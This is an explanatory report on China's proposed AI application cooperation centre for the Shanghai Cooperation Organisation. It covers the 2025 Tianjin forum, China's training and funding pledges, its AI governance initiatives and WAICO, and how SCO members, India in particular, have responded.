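# China's proposed AI cooperation centre for the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the 2025 Tianjin forum

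## What did China propose at the Tianjin forum in May 2025?

China proposed the China–SCO AI application cooperation centre on 29 May 2025 at a forum in the northern port city of Tianjin. The centre is meant to help members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a bloc of ten Eurasian states, develop and use artificial intelligence. China set out the proposal in the China-SCO Member States AI Application Cooperation Center Construction Plan (the Construction Plan) and invited SCO members to join in building the centre. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025) that the plan's goals include training people, closer industrial cooperation and better open-source services. China's president, Xi Jinping, has since repeated the offer at two SCO summits.

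### The SCO and how it decides

The SCO (2017) traces its origin to agreements that China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Tajikistan signed in 1996 and 1997 on building military confidence and reducing forces along their borders. Uzbekistan later joined the five, and the six states founded the organisation in Shanghai on 15 June 2001. India and Pakistan became full members in 2017 and Belarus in 2024. Iran is also a member, bringing the total to ten. The same ten states were members after the September 2026 summit in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, according to Fergana's *SCO Leaders Sign 28 Agreements at Bishkek Anniversary Summit*. By the SCO's own figures, the members have over 3.4 billion people and about a quarter of the world's GDP.

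The SCO's work runs from counter-terrorism to trade and culture, but it is not a defence alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, says its core members, China and Russia, both see it as part of a strategy to make the global order "fairer" for non-Western states. An offer of Chinese AI to other members fits both that aim and an ordinary commercial one.

Under the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, SCO bodies decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision, including one on the centre, by objecting. India and China can each block the other's proposals. But a member with no interest in a particular cooperation project may stay out of it without stopping the others, and may join later. Creating a new SCO body is harder because it requires a decision by the heads of state and an additional protocol to the Charter.

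### The forum

The Tianjin city government and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central economic planning agency, hosted the forum. Neither is part of the SCO. In July 2026, the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan for international AI cooperation, whose eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

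The forum's official theme was "Intelligence Converges in China, Wisdom Benefits SCO". Experts from China and abroad discussed technical breakthroughs, development paths, examples of AI in use, risks and regulation, according to China Daily's *China–SCO forum on artificial intelligence held in Tianjin* (2025). That report appeared on a Tianjin government website, so it is one host's account of its own event. The forum also had an exhibition, with a performance by humanoid robots. According to GMT8 Press' *Build an international communication platform* (2025), 23 AI companies exhibited. That report is the only source for the figure, and GMT8 Press is an English-language news site whose unsigned items read like machine translation from Chinese.

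Huang Ru, a member of the Party Leading Group of the NDRC, spoke for the Chinese side. According to China Daily's *China proposes multiple initiatives at SCO AI forum* (2025), Huang said that China had filed over 1.5 million AI patent applications by April 2025, nearly 40 percent of the world total, and that it would provide the world with more "AI public goods". The number of patent applications a country files is only loosely tied to how good its AI is. Huang also said that cooperation on AI would invigorate the SCO economies and help to bridge the digital divide between countries with advanced technology and those without it.

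The most concrete remark by a guest came from Azat Ibraimov, who directs a centre in Kyrgyzstan's Presidential Administration that monitors whether officials carry out presidential decisions. He told the forum that private Kyrgyz companies were already using open-source products from Chinese AI firms to develop their own large language models, the kind of AI system that produces text. The Chinese sources call a model open-source if anyone can download and adapt its trained weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour). A small country that starts from such a model skips the most expensive step, training one from scratch. Ibraimov's remarks, as carried in China Daily's *SCO member states encouraged to collaborate in bridging digital divide* (2025), do not name the companies or the models, so they can't be used to check how far the work had got.

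Azizjon Azimi, who chairs an AI council at Tajikistan's ministry for industry and new technologies, pointed out that his country is a major producer of hydropower and could supply resources for training China's most advanced models, which takes a great deal of electricity. He hoped the arrangement would help more ventures like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-source models, to emerge. His reported remarks don't include a quantity of power, a price or a Chinese partner, or specify whether Chinese firms would build data centres in Tajikistan or buy the electricity across the border.

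Oleg Kopylov, a deputy secretary-general of the SCO, hoped all the members would cooperate on AI, and named logistics, education and healthcare as fields for cooperation. According to Xinhua's *China, SCO countries expand cooperation in AI applications* (2025), he also promised better connections between the members' AI and digital infrastructure, and more academic exchange. He did not mention the centre in these reported remarks.

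*China-SCO 2025 Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Forum* (2025), an account by Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, describes a closed dialogue on AI policy. There the deputy minister, Tatstsyana Ruskevich, asked that the SCO support its members in promoting "digital sovereignty" and "technological equality". The account does not mention the centre either. Ruskevich talked about what members should be able to control themselves, a slightly different emphasis from that of the hosts, for whom Huang talked about what China could provide.

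### The four-point proposal

Besides the plan for a centre, China proposed four initiatives: more communication on policy, deeper technical collaboration, wider practical application of AI, and stronger "security governance". According to China Daily, participants would build on these by jointly developing high-quality datasets and language corpora and jointly researching advanced AI.

A corpus is a large body of text used to train a language model. A model handles a language poorly if it was trained on little text in that language, and there is far less text online in Kyrgyz or Tajik than in Russian or Chinese. Shared corpora could therefore matter a good deal to the Central Asian members, and would also be useful to Chinese developers. But the report names no languages, institutions or dates, so the follow-up is only a stated intention.

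The reporting does not explain what "security governance" would include. The English wording also varies, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. One of the forum's discussion topics appears as "security risks and regulatory governance" in the China Daily report and as "safety risks and regulatory governance" in the captions of Xinhua's *China-SCO AI Cooperation Forum held in China's Tianjin* (2025). The heading could therefore cover cyberattacks, data leaks, political control of content, unreliable products or dangerous behaviour by advanced models. No account of the forum describes a proposed test, standard, incident-reporting system or regulator. He (2025), in *China-SCO AI forum charts path toward inclusive digital development*, a commentary from the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, repeats the four points without adding detail on this one.

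### What "AI application" means here

One of the products shown in Tianjin, an automatic navigation system for farm machinery, illustrates the plain sense of "application" in the centre's name. Nongxin, a Tianjin company, makes the system, and in May 2025 one of its technicians, Ji Jiangtao, was teaching farmers to use it in Ussuriysk, in Russia's Far East. Farmers there were using it to sow soybeans. The machine finds its own position and follows a route the farmer has set in advance, while an algorithm keeps correcting its path. It can drive in straight lines, curves and circles, and it makes the U-turn at the end of a row by itself (China Daily, 2025).

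Here the AI is a finished product, which a company sells through a local distributor along with some training. The company told reporters that it had sold dozens of systems to Russia. The trade is real but small, and the evidence for its benefits comes from the seller and the distributor, with no figures on yields or costs. He gives two more similar examples: robots that clean solar panels at a power plant in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, and a smartphone system that wheat farmers in Punjab, Pakistan, use to manage irrigation and fertiliser.

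All three were running before the centre existed, so Chinese firms did not need it to reach SCO customers. Depending on the plan, the centre might add speed and scale, and help countries that want to build something of their own.

### The Construction Plan, function by function

No full text of the Construction Plan has been found in Chinese or English, though one may well exist. The fullest summary is GMT8 Press' *China welcomes willing member countries of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2025), which is again unsigned and in rough English. It lists four functions for the centre, then measures that seem to follow the same order.

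The first function is to strengthen the foundations of AI development, which here means data. China and its partners would jointly build datasets and corpora, and would promote what the summary calls "the orderly cross-border flow of data security". This wording is probably a garbled version of a stock Chinese phrase about the safe and orderly flow of data across borders. Moving data across borders would be the hardest part to carry out, because several SCO members, including China and Russia, restrict what data may leave the country.

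The second part of the proposal covers open-source and open services. The centre would offer shared data and shared models as public services, help to develop "sovereign large models", and set up mutual recognition of standards. A sovereign model is normally one that a country controls itself, which fits the wish that Ruskevich expressed. The summary leaves out who would own these models and whether they would start from Chinese ones, so it is unclear how much control a country would get. One likely route is to download a Chinese model and adapt it, as the Kyrgyz companies did. Whoever does that can run the model on their own machines without fear that the supplier will switch it off, but they also inherit whatever the original developer trained into it and may rely on that developer for the next version. Under mutual recognition of standards, a product that passes in one country would not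 need to pass again in another. The main exporter would gain most from this, at least at first.

The third function is industrial cooperation, through a "green channel", or fast track, connecting sellers of AI products with buyers. A company like Nongxin is the obvious user. The fourth is talent, for which the centre would design training courses and arrange personnel exchanges and study tours. The number of training places was announced only later.

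Together, the measures suggest a bargain in which China would supply models, products and teaching, and the other members would supply data and places to use AI. In line with this, an NDRC official at the forum described the SCO countries as having abundant data and diverse uses for the technology. The list has no item on computing power or energy, so Azimi's hydropower has no obvious place in it. It also has no function for safety or security governance, apart from the garbled phrase about data, even though China made such governance one of its four points on the same day.

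The summaries also omit nearly all the details needed to set up the centre, including its site, budget, legal form, governing body and timetable. Nor do they specify what, if anything, a country would have to contribute by joining, such as money, data or staff.

### A Chinese document with an invitation

Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation gives the plan a firmer status than this. Its entry *Announced China-SCO Construction Plan for the AI Application Cooperation Centre* records the document as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", released jointly by China and the SCO and "adopted" on 29 May 2025. A companion entry, *China-SCO Construction Plan for the AI Application Cooperation Centre*, lists China as the only implementer.

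The second entry is more accurate. Xinhua wrote that China had invited the members, and GMT8 Press that China had released the plan and welcomed any member willing to take part. CADE's *SCO members invited to join new AI cooperation plan*, an outside digest, also describes the centre as China's proposal. The organisation may have looked like a co-author because the document has "SCO" in its title and an SCO deputy secretary-general spoke at the forum. But that speech does not bind anyone. Under the Charter, SCO bodies make the organisation's decisions by consensus, and no account of the forum mentions such a decision.

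The SCO's later language is consistent with this. In June 2026 its secretary-general, Nurlan Yermekbayev, praised "the decision of the Chinese side" to establish the centre (SCO, 2026). When members want a new permanent body, they amend the Charter. BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* reports that they did so at Bishkek in September 2026 for two security bodies, the Universal Center and the Anti-Drug Center. The amendment did not cover the AI centre.

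So the plan was "adopted" only in the sense that China had settled on it and published it. The Charter does allow some members to carry out a project without the others. The centre could take that form if governments signed up, but none of the reports from Tianjin names one that did.

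## What training, technology and money does China offer SCO countries?

China makes some offers only to SCO members and others to all developing countries. Apart from the centre itself, Xi did not mention AI in his large pledges to the SCO, and China has not specified a share for the SCO in its large AI pledges.

Xi Jinping made most of the SCO pledges at the Tianjin summit (*Full text of Xi Jinping's speech at 25th Meeting*, 2025) and added one in Bishkek a year later (*Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at 26th Meeting*, 2026). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, made the first general AI pledges (*Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, 2024). Xi expanded them at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

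| Offer | Announced | For whom | Amount and period | AI named in the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luban Workshops (vocational training sites) | 1 September 2025 | SCO members | 10 over five years | No |
| "Human resources" training places | 1 September 2025 | SCO members | 10,000 over five years | No |
| Grant | 1 September 2025 | SCO members | 2 billion yuan by the end of 2025 | No |
| Loans to banks | 1 September 2025 | Banks in the SCO Interbank Consortium | 10 billion yuan over three years | No |
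| Technological cooperation projects | 1 September 2026 | SCO members | 100 over three years | No |
| AI workshops and seminars | September 2024 | Mainly developing countries | 10 by the end of 2025 | Yes |
| AI training and seminar places | 17 July 2026 | Developing countries | 5,000 over five years | Yes |
| MAZU weather-warning system | 17 July 2026 | 30 countries | Over five years | Yes |

### The pledges to SCO members

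China Daily (2025) called the Luban Workshops "vocational education", which is closer to what Xi promised than the AI programme some of the press described. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, for example, used the headline *China To Open 10 AI-focused Luban Workshops In SCO Nations* (2025). Xi mentioned AI earlier in the speech, as the last item in a list of fields for cooperation that began with energy and infrastructure, but not in his pledge of the workshops. SCO countries already had ten Luban Workshops, according to China Daily.

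A Luban Workshop can still teach something close to AI. In China Daily's *SCO delegates explore Luban Workshop model in Tianjin*, a postgraduate at East Kazakhstan Technical University describes how the university used Chinese equipment to set up a course and laboratory in smart transport. Some of the ten new workshops may well cover AI, but the pledge doesn't require it. The same is true of the 10,000 training places and of the speech's other promises to double the number of SCO scholarships from 2026 and start an SCO doctoral programme.

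The grant was worth about $281 million, according to Xinhua's *Xi addresses SCO summit meeting in China's Tianjin* (2025). Xi did not divide it by country or purpose, and in Bishkek a year later he did not report how much China had paid out. The loans go to member banks of the SCO's Interbank Consortium. A government or company that wanted a loan for a data centre would presumably have to borrow from one of those banks, in competition with road and factory projects.

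In Bishkek, Xi promised the 100 technological cooperation projects in the same sentence as the AI centre, but he listed them separately, alongside solar and wind power. Counting them as 100 AI projects would be a mistake.

Two smaller programmes are closer to AI training specifically for SCO countries. A forum in Karamay, in western China, launched a digital training programme for 1,000 people in June 2026, according to CGTN's *SCO member states gather in Karamay to boost cross-border digital cooperation* (2026). "Digital" could mean AI or ordinary office software. AI is named explicitly in the other programme, a ten-day summer camp in Xi'an in July 2026. Students from SCO states attended lectures and visited companies, according to *SCO University's summer camp concludes at XJTU* (2026), an account by the host, Xi'an Jiaotong University.

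### The AI offers to all developing countries

Wang's 2024 proposal, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, contains ten actions under five headings: infrastructure, AI in industry, training, data, and safety. Capacity building means helping countries develop and use AI themselves. The plan includes work on "AI language resources", similar to the shared corpora that China proposed in Tianjin. It gives a firm number only for workshops and seminars, which total ten.

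The 5,000 AI training places pledged in July 2026 are a much larger promise (Fortune, 2026). Spread over five years, they come to 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. If 100 countries shared them equally, each would get ten a year, and the nine SCO members other than China would get 90 between them. The SCO's own 10,000 general training places come to 2,000 a year. If one in ten of those dealt with AI, the SCO would gain 200 AI places a year, more than twice the 90 from the AI pledge. The general places could therefore matter more to SCO members than the AI pledge, depending on what they teach.

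The China Meteorological Administration has already developed MAZU, the weather-warning system. Dockworkers at a port in Djibouti get warnings of extreme weather 24 hours ahead by text message and on display boards, according to *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026), a China News Service commentary on the July pledges. By April 2026, China had installed the system in seven countries, including Pakistan, and more than 40 were using it through the cloud, according to *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on trends in global AI governance. Since over 40 countries already had cloud access, the promise to reach 30 probably refers to local installation.

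Vladimir Norov, a former SCO secretary-general who now chairs a Central Asian AI association, suggested that MAZU could become a pilot project for Central Asia, which depends heavily on monitoring its water. He was speaking in Xinhua's Russian-language interview *Создание Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области искусственного интеллекта является исторической вехой* (2026) and did not mention any agreement to do this.

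The NDRC's action plan, which came out on the same day as Xi's July pledges, is the broadest of the general offers. Its eight initiatives, as Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists them, cover:

- high-quality data
- access to AI computing power
- open-source sharing
- wider use of AI across sectors
- joint training
- rules and standards
- AI safety governance
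- AI for the common good

The NDRC has gone further here than it did in Tianjin, since the four functions in the summary of the Construction Plan don't include computing power or safety governance. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds that China will set up international platforms for industrial cooperation and promote AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. But the published summaries give no prices, country quotas or amounts of computing power.

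Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) presents the plan as a list of tasks for the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, although the NDRC does not name that body. If the consultancy is right, much of this help may reach SCO countries through that organisation rather than the SCO.

### Evidence of people trained

Three of the general courses have published headcounts. The second workshop in the capacity-building series brought 37 representatives from 35 developing countries, about one per country, to Tsinghua University in Beijing for six days in May 2025, according to *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (Zhao, 2025). Zhao counts nearly 40 countries and international organisations, including several SCO members.

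The third workshop opened in Shanghai on 20 October 2025. *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes the participants as government officials, and Yao and colleagues count 38 of them, from 21 countries. The participants studied governance, ethics, industrial uses and education. Three days later, officials from Pakistan and Kazakhstan attended a session at a Shanghai research institute, apparently as part of the same workshop, where Chinese technology companies presented their products. Bi (2025), in *AI for all*, describes the presentations as "solutions sharing", and they also gave the companies a chance to sell to people who advise on what their governments buy.

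The best-documented course ran in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026. China's science ministry hosted it for 21 people from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026) lists 18 lecturers, whose subjects ranged from sensing in steel production and machine vision to business models for AI smartphones. A lecturer from Fudan's School of Marxism discussed AI and China's governance model. With so many subjects in two weeks, the course looks more like a survey of the Chinese industry than training for engineers.

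The three courses taught 96 people in just under a year, but that is not the full total. The same ministry began a 15-day course on industrial AI in June 2026 for experts from ten countries, according to China Daily's *AI experts from 10 countries attend industrial AI training in Shanghai* (2026). Still, 1,000 places a year would be far more than any of these reports show. It is unclear whether China met Wang's target of ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The foreign ministry numbered the October workshop as the third, though the ten may include events outside that series.

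Universities also run courses. More than 50 Uzbek schoolteachers finished a week of AI training in Guangzhou in August 2026, and a group of university instructors was due to follow, according to China Daily's *AI empowerment training program boosts Sino-Uzbek educational cooperation* (2026). The group of schoolteachers, all from one country, was larger than the group on any of the three government courses. The accounts of all these courses come almost entirely from the organisers and Chinese state media, and none mentions any test of what participants learned or any check on how they used it after returning home.

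### What a country with few engineers could gain

A ministry in Kyrgyzstan that wanted an assistant to answer farmers' questions in Kyrgyz could start from an open-source model, as some Kyrgyz companies already do. A few engineers could download the model, train it further on Kyrgyz text and farming documents, test its answers and put it on a server. They would need far less computing power than the original developer did, but they would still need some to adapt the model and run it every day.

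The local text improves the answers and can also lower the cost. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and suppliers usually charge by the token. A common English word is often one token. Yao and colleagues point out that a model with little training in a language may split a single word into several tokens, sometimes more than ten, so users pay several times as much to express the same thing. Their examples are Thai, Swahili and Amharic, but smaller Central Asian languages could have the same problem.

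Developers outside the SCO have already built working models on Chinese ones. A Ugandan team built Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages, on Qwen 3, an open-source model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national AI programme used another Qwen model as the base for a Southeast Asian model that can run on consumer hardware. The Fudan report, which gives both examples, does not compare their quality with that of the leading commercial models.

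Central Asian officials have asked for this kind of help. At a forum in Nanjing in December 2026, Takhir Allakov of Turkmenistan's national telecoms company said he hoped China would cooperate on talent, regional language models and digital infrastructure. Turkmenistan is not an SCO member, but its neighbours have similar needs. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that Nanjing University and four Central Asian universities launched an initiative at the forum that is to include a joint research platform.

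Computing power is the scarcest of these inputs in poor countries. China News Service cites a World Bank finding that low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. SCO members are mostly middle-income, so the figure overstates their shortage. The concrete projects in Central Asia are commercial rather than aid. Xinhua reports that a Kazakh company plans a 100-hectare AI and computing cluster in an industrial park it is developing with Chinese partners, and that a Nanjing manufacturer is selling cooling equipment for the region's data centres. These projects may be useful, but a ministry with a small budget would still have to pay for access.

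### Would the help create dependence?

Yao and colleagues, writing from within China, argue that cooperation fails to transfer real ability if it stops at buying equipment, connecting to a platform or attending brief training. A country that adopts one supplier's cloud, chips and models builds its data formats, contracts and staff skills around them, so leaving becomes more expensive each year. It may supply raw data to foreign firms and then pay for the products they make from it.

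They want cooperation to move from "technology export" to building capacity jointly, through local computing infrastructure, long-term education, models for neglected languages and the ability to test AI for safety. The English edition, Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, uses "technology transfer" instead of "technology export", which is confusing because many poorer countries want real technology transfer. Their examples of lock-in are mainly Western, but it can happen with a supplier from any country. A two-week tour of Shanghai companies falls short of their standard, even though they count the October 2025 workshop among China's achievements.

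Chinese companies also have an ordinary commercial interest here. Shanghai International Studies University's *乌兹别克斯坦人工智能行业发展研究报告* (2026), a study of Uzbekistan's AI industry for Shanghai firms going abroad, describes the country as an entry point to Central Asia and a test market for Chinese companies. Uzbekistan is still assembling its data, computing power and workforce, so an early supplier can influence what is built later.

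The main reply is that open-source models differ from platforms because the supplier cannot switch off a downloaded copy. A country can also change models, as Singapore's programme did when it moved from Llama, made by the American company Meta, to Qwen. The switch is good evidence that a country can avoid being locked into one model, but weaker evidence about data centres and government cloud systems, which are much harder to replace. Singapore also has plenty of engineers, and a country with only a handful may be unable to do the work of switching.

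Another weak point is that future versions of these models may not be open. Arcesati, in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project on the July 2026 conference, notes media reports that China may restrict access to its open-source models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor, says Chinese firms might stop releasing them because training costs keep rising and more powerful models are riskier to publish. She thinks Xi's speech showed that China was not yet ready to give up on open source. But she also sees the models' popularity as an opportunity for China to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the full range of Chinese hardware, models and services. In her view, this could happen if users who start with a free model go on to pay for cloud services.

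How far this goes will depend partly on whether governments learn from more than one supplier, as several in Central Asia already do. More than 800 executives and experts from nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, took part in a 2026 programme with Stanford University and OpenAI's training arm, according to The Caspian Post's *Azerbaijan Joins Kazakhstan's “AI Leaders 2026” Program*. IT Park Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Launches AI Leaders 2026 Program with Stanford and OpenAI* reports that Uzbekistan's part began in April with over 100 executives, some from government institutions. That was four months before Uzbek schoolteachers went to Guangzhou.

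## How does the centre fit China's AI diplomacy and the SCO's own agreements?

The SCO centre is one of several that China plans with regional groups. In July 2026 China also promised cooperation centres with partners from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to the SCO's *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Opens in Shanghai* (2026). The SCO has been making its own agreements on AI since 2022. China is a party to them, but the published ones do not mention the centre.

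### China's principles for governing AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The initiative is a list of suggestions that do not bind any country, including China.

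Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, concerns relations between countries. In it, China says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China also calls for open-source AI and objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which in practice means American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

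On safety, the initiative recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping them under human control and making their actions traceable. It also calls for protecting privacy, avoiding discrimination and giving developing countries a greater say in the rules. China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

The Global Governance Initiative has a similar name but a much wider scope. Xi (2025) proposed it in Tianjin on 1 September 2025 in *Pooling the Strength of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization To Improve Global Governance*, a speech to SCO members and other invited countries. Its five principles are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions", and they apply to world politics in general. CADE's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high*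 describes AI as one of the initiative's focus areas. However, Xi mentioned AI in the speech only to offer the centre, between a promise of solar and wind power and an invitation to use China's Beidou satellite navigation system.

### From principles to institutions

China first took its 2023 ideas to the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's proposed resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. The resolution is not binding, but other countries can cite it without endorsing a Chinese initiative by name, as the SCO has done. In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a longer list of tasks covering infrastructure, data, standards and safety.

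That same month China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) lists capacity building in developing countries and closer alignment of governance rules and technical standards among WAICO's intended aims. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, so it will have member states and a treaty. As far as the published record shows, the SCO centre has neither.

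The centre and WAICO could easily duplicate each other's work, since the Construction Plan also covers training, data and the mutual recognition of standards. No published agreement divides the tasks between them. In *Address by the President of the Republic of Uzbekistan Shavkat Mirziyoyev* (2026), Mirziyoyev told the Bishkek summit that the SCO should be among WAICO's first partners, which implies that it was not yet one.

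### Does the centre come from the 2023 initiative?

No known document on the centre cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, though the full Construction Plan might. Xi did not mention the initiative in the Tianjin speech in which he offered the centre. According to the SCO, the centre's director, Pan Jingyu, told the organisation's secretary-general in June 2026 that the centre originated in that speech.

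The connection therefore rests on common authorship and similar wording. The Construction Plan stresses open-source services and help for other countries, which fits the 2023 initiative well. Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement*, part of a database on China's international media and technology ties, says the SCO's 2025 pledge to make AI "open, inclusive, universally beneficial, fair, and for good" echoes the initiative. Chinese commentators have also presented the SCO's practical projects as a contribution to governance. Teng Bingsheng, a professor at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, told China Daily that such cooperation adds an "SCO approach" to global AI governance.

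Some of the wording that the 2025 Tianjin Declaration shares with China's 2023 initiative varies by language. In the English version in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, members promise to put people first, pursue "AI for good" and improve the "controllability" of AI, three ideas that also appear in the initiative. The SCO's Russian text of the same passage has "accountability" instead of "controllability" and refers only to benefiting all humanity. The translator probably worked from the Chinese version, which would mean that the Declaration's wording is closer to the initiative's in Chinese than in Russian.

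African countries welcomed the initiative by name in a joint action plan with China in September 2024, as Lingua Sinica records, but the SCO's summit texts of 2025 and 2026 do not name it. India's presence can't fully explain the omission, because the initiative is also missing from a 2025 statement that India did not join.

### What SCO members agreed among themselves

The science and education ministries of SCO members drew up a programme of cooperation on AI dated 16 September 2022, 13 months before Xi announced China's initiative. It covers joint research, start-ups, investment, training, data for training and testing AI, and better access to hardware. China later proposed much of this for its centre, though not the hardware access. The programme has no budget, and interested members have to agree each joint project separately.

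The programme left the practical measures to a roadmap, which took almost three years. The SCO dates the roadmap to 12 June 2025 in Chengdu, two weeks after the Tianjin forum. Science ministers met there that day under China's minister, Yin Hejun, according to China Daily's *SCO ministers reaffirm sci-tech cooperation in Chengdu* (2025). They reviewed plans for cooperation on innovation and progress on joint research, according to Xinhua's *SCO members discuss sci-tech cooperation* (2025). No text of the roadmap has been found, so its projects and deadlines are unknown.

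| SCO document | Date | Is India a party? | Is China's centre mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cooperation programme | 16 September 2022 | Yes | No |
| Chengdu roadmap | 12 June 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| Tianjin Declaration | 1 September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Statement on AI | 1 September 2025 | No | No |
| Bishkek Declaration | 1 September 2026 | Yes | No |

In the Tianjin Declaration, the members affirm that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and base this on the 2024 UN resolution. They also call for the Chengdu roadmap to go ahead and say they are ready to cooperate on preventing risks. The language on risk mostly repeats their July 2024 declaration, as quoted in TASS's *SCO countries to work on preventing AI risks*, but adds transparency and inclusiveness to the qualities AI should have.

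The separate statement on AI is more detailed. In the SCO's Russian text, the members intend to:

- support a central role for the UN in decisions on AI
- connect their AI infrastructure projects
- expand training and university exchanges
- use the SCO's Interbank Consortium to help finance AI projects
- coordinate their strategies, regulations and technical standards

They also welcome AI Journey, a Russian conference, and a Chinese plan for AI capacity building, almost certainly the one Wang Yi presented in 2024. Their closest reference to the centre is a promise to promote cooperation on AI applications "on a voluntary basis". Project finance is also voluntary, and the statement sets no sums or dates, so a member could do very little and still comply.

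The SCO gave computing power more attention in 2026. In April, digital technology ministers approved a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry, according to the SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum* (2026). They called such infrastructure critical to "technological sovereignty". The heads of state adopted the concept in Bishkek and signed a memorandum on AI, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). The data centres would fill a gap in the known outline of China's centre, but it is unclear who would pay for them.

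The Bishkek Declaration borrows from the Global Governance Initiative without naming it. Xi had said that all countries should be equal participants, decision-makers and beneficiaries in global governance, and the members now call for equality in the same three roles. Evidently, all ten members, including India, can agree to China's language when the initiative is not named.

### Where India stands

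The SCO's Russian text of the AI statement also lists nine members and leaves out India, so the omission is not a translation error. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, is among the ten leaders listed at the end of the Tianjin Declaration. The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate* (2025), an Indian news agency report, was therefore right that India had joined the Declaration's commitments on AI, but it did not mention the separate statement. MLex's *China, other SCO members pledge to deepen global cooperation on AI* (2025) attributed that statement to the SCO's leaders in general, which could lead readers to think India had backed it.

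India often stays out of Chinese projects in this way. The Tianjin and Bishkek declarations each contain a paragraph supporting China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Both list the countries that support it, and India is not among them. This lets the SCO publish a text that one member does not support, and India does not have to block the other nine.

India does not appear to have given a public reason for staying off the AI statement. It may have objected to welcoming China's capacity-building plan, or to coordinating regulations and technical standards with a rival. In *SCO's China test*, Singhi and Sharma (2026) describe the general problem as whether India can cooperate without trusting Beijing. India also needs Chinese help less than most members do. The Tribune reports that the Indian government has set aside 103 billion rupees over five years for AI, and that Modi agreed a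 separate AI initiative with Japan just before travelling to Tianjin.

A general objection to working on AI within the SCO is a less likely explanation. India's science ministry is among the parties to the 2022 programme. At a forum on civilisation in Delhi in November 2026, Modi suggested that SCO countries use AI to translate ancient texts faster, according to *PM Modi pitches cultural diplomacy as key to global peace* (2026). His idea would not require any Chinese institution.

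India is also missing from WAICO's founding list, as is Iran. The other eight SCO members signed in July 2026, though more countries may have joined since. Iran had supported the AI statement a year earlier, so its absence probably has a different cause from India's. India's position matters to the centre mainly because of the country's size. A Chinese-led centre could work without India, but it would lack the SCO's most populous member and a great deal of the data and technical talent.

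### Other proposals for AI centres

Two Central Asian countries, Tajikistan and Kazakhstan, have AI centres of their own to promote. Tajikistan's is a proposed regional centre in its capital, Dushanbe, and Kazakhstan's is an international centre called Alem.AI. The Tianjin Declaration mentions both cautiously. Members "noted" a proposal to use Alem.AI to spread innovation, and they welcomed a July 2025 UN resolution on AI in Central Asia, which notes the idea of the Dushanbe centre. CADE's summary overstates this by saying that the Declaration "supports" the Dushanbe centre.

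The members also noted proposals for an SCO mechanism for AI cooperation. The Declaration does not specify who made the proposals or what the mechanism would do. It could be a regular meeting of officials, or a permanent office that could oversee projects, including China's.

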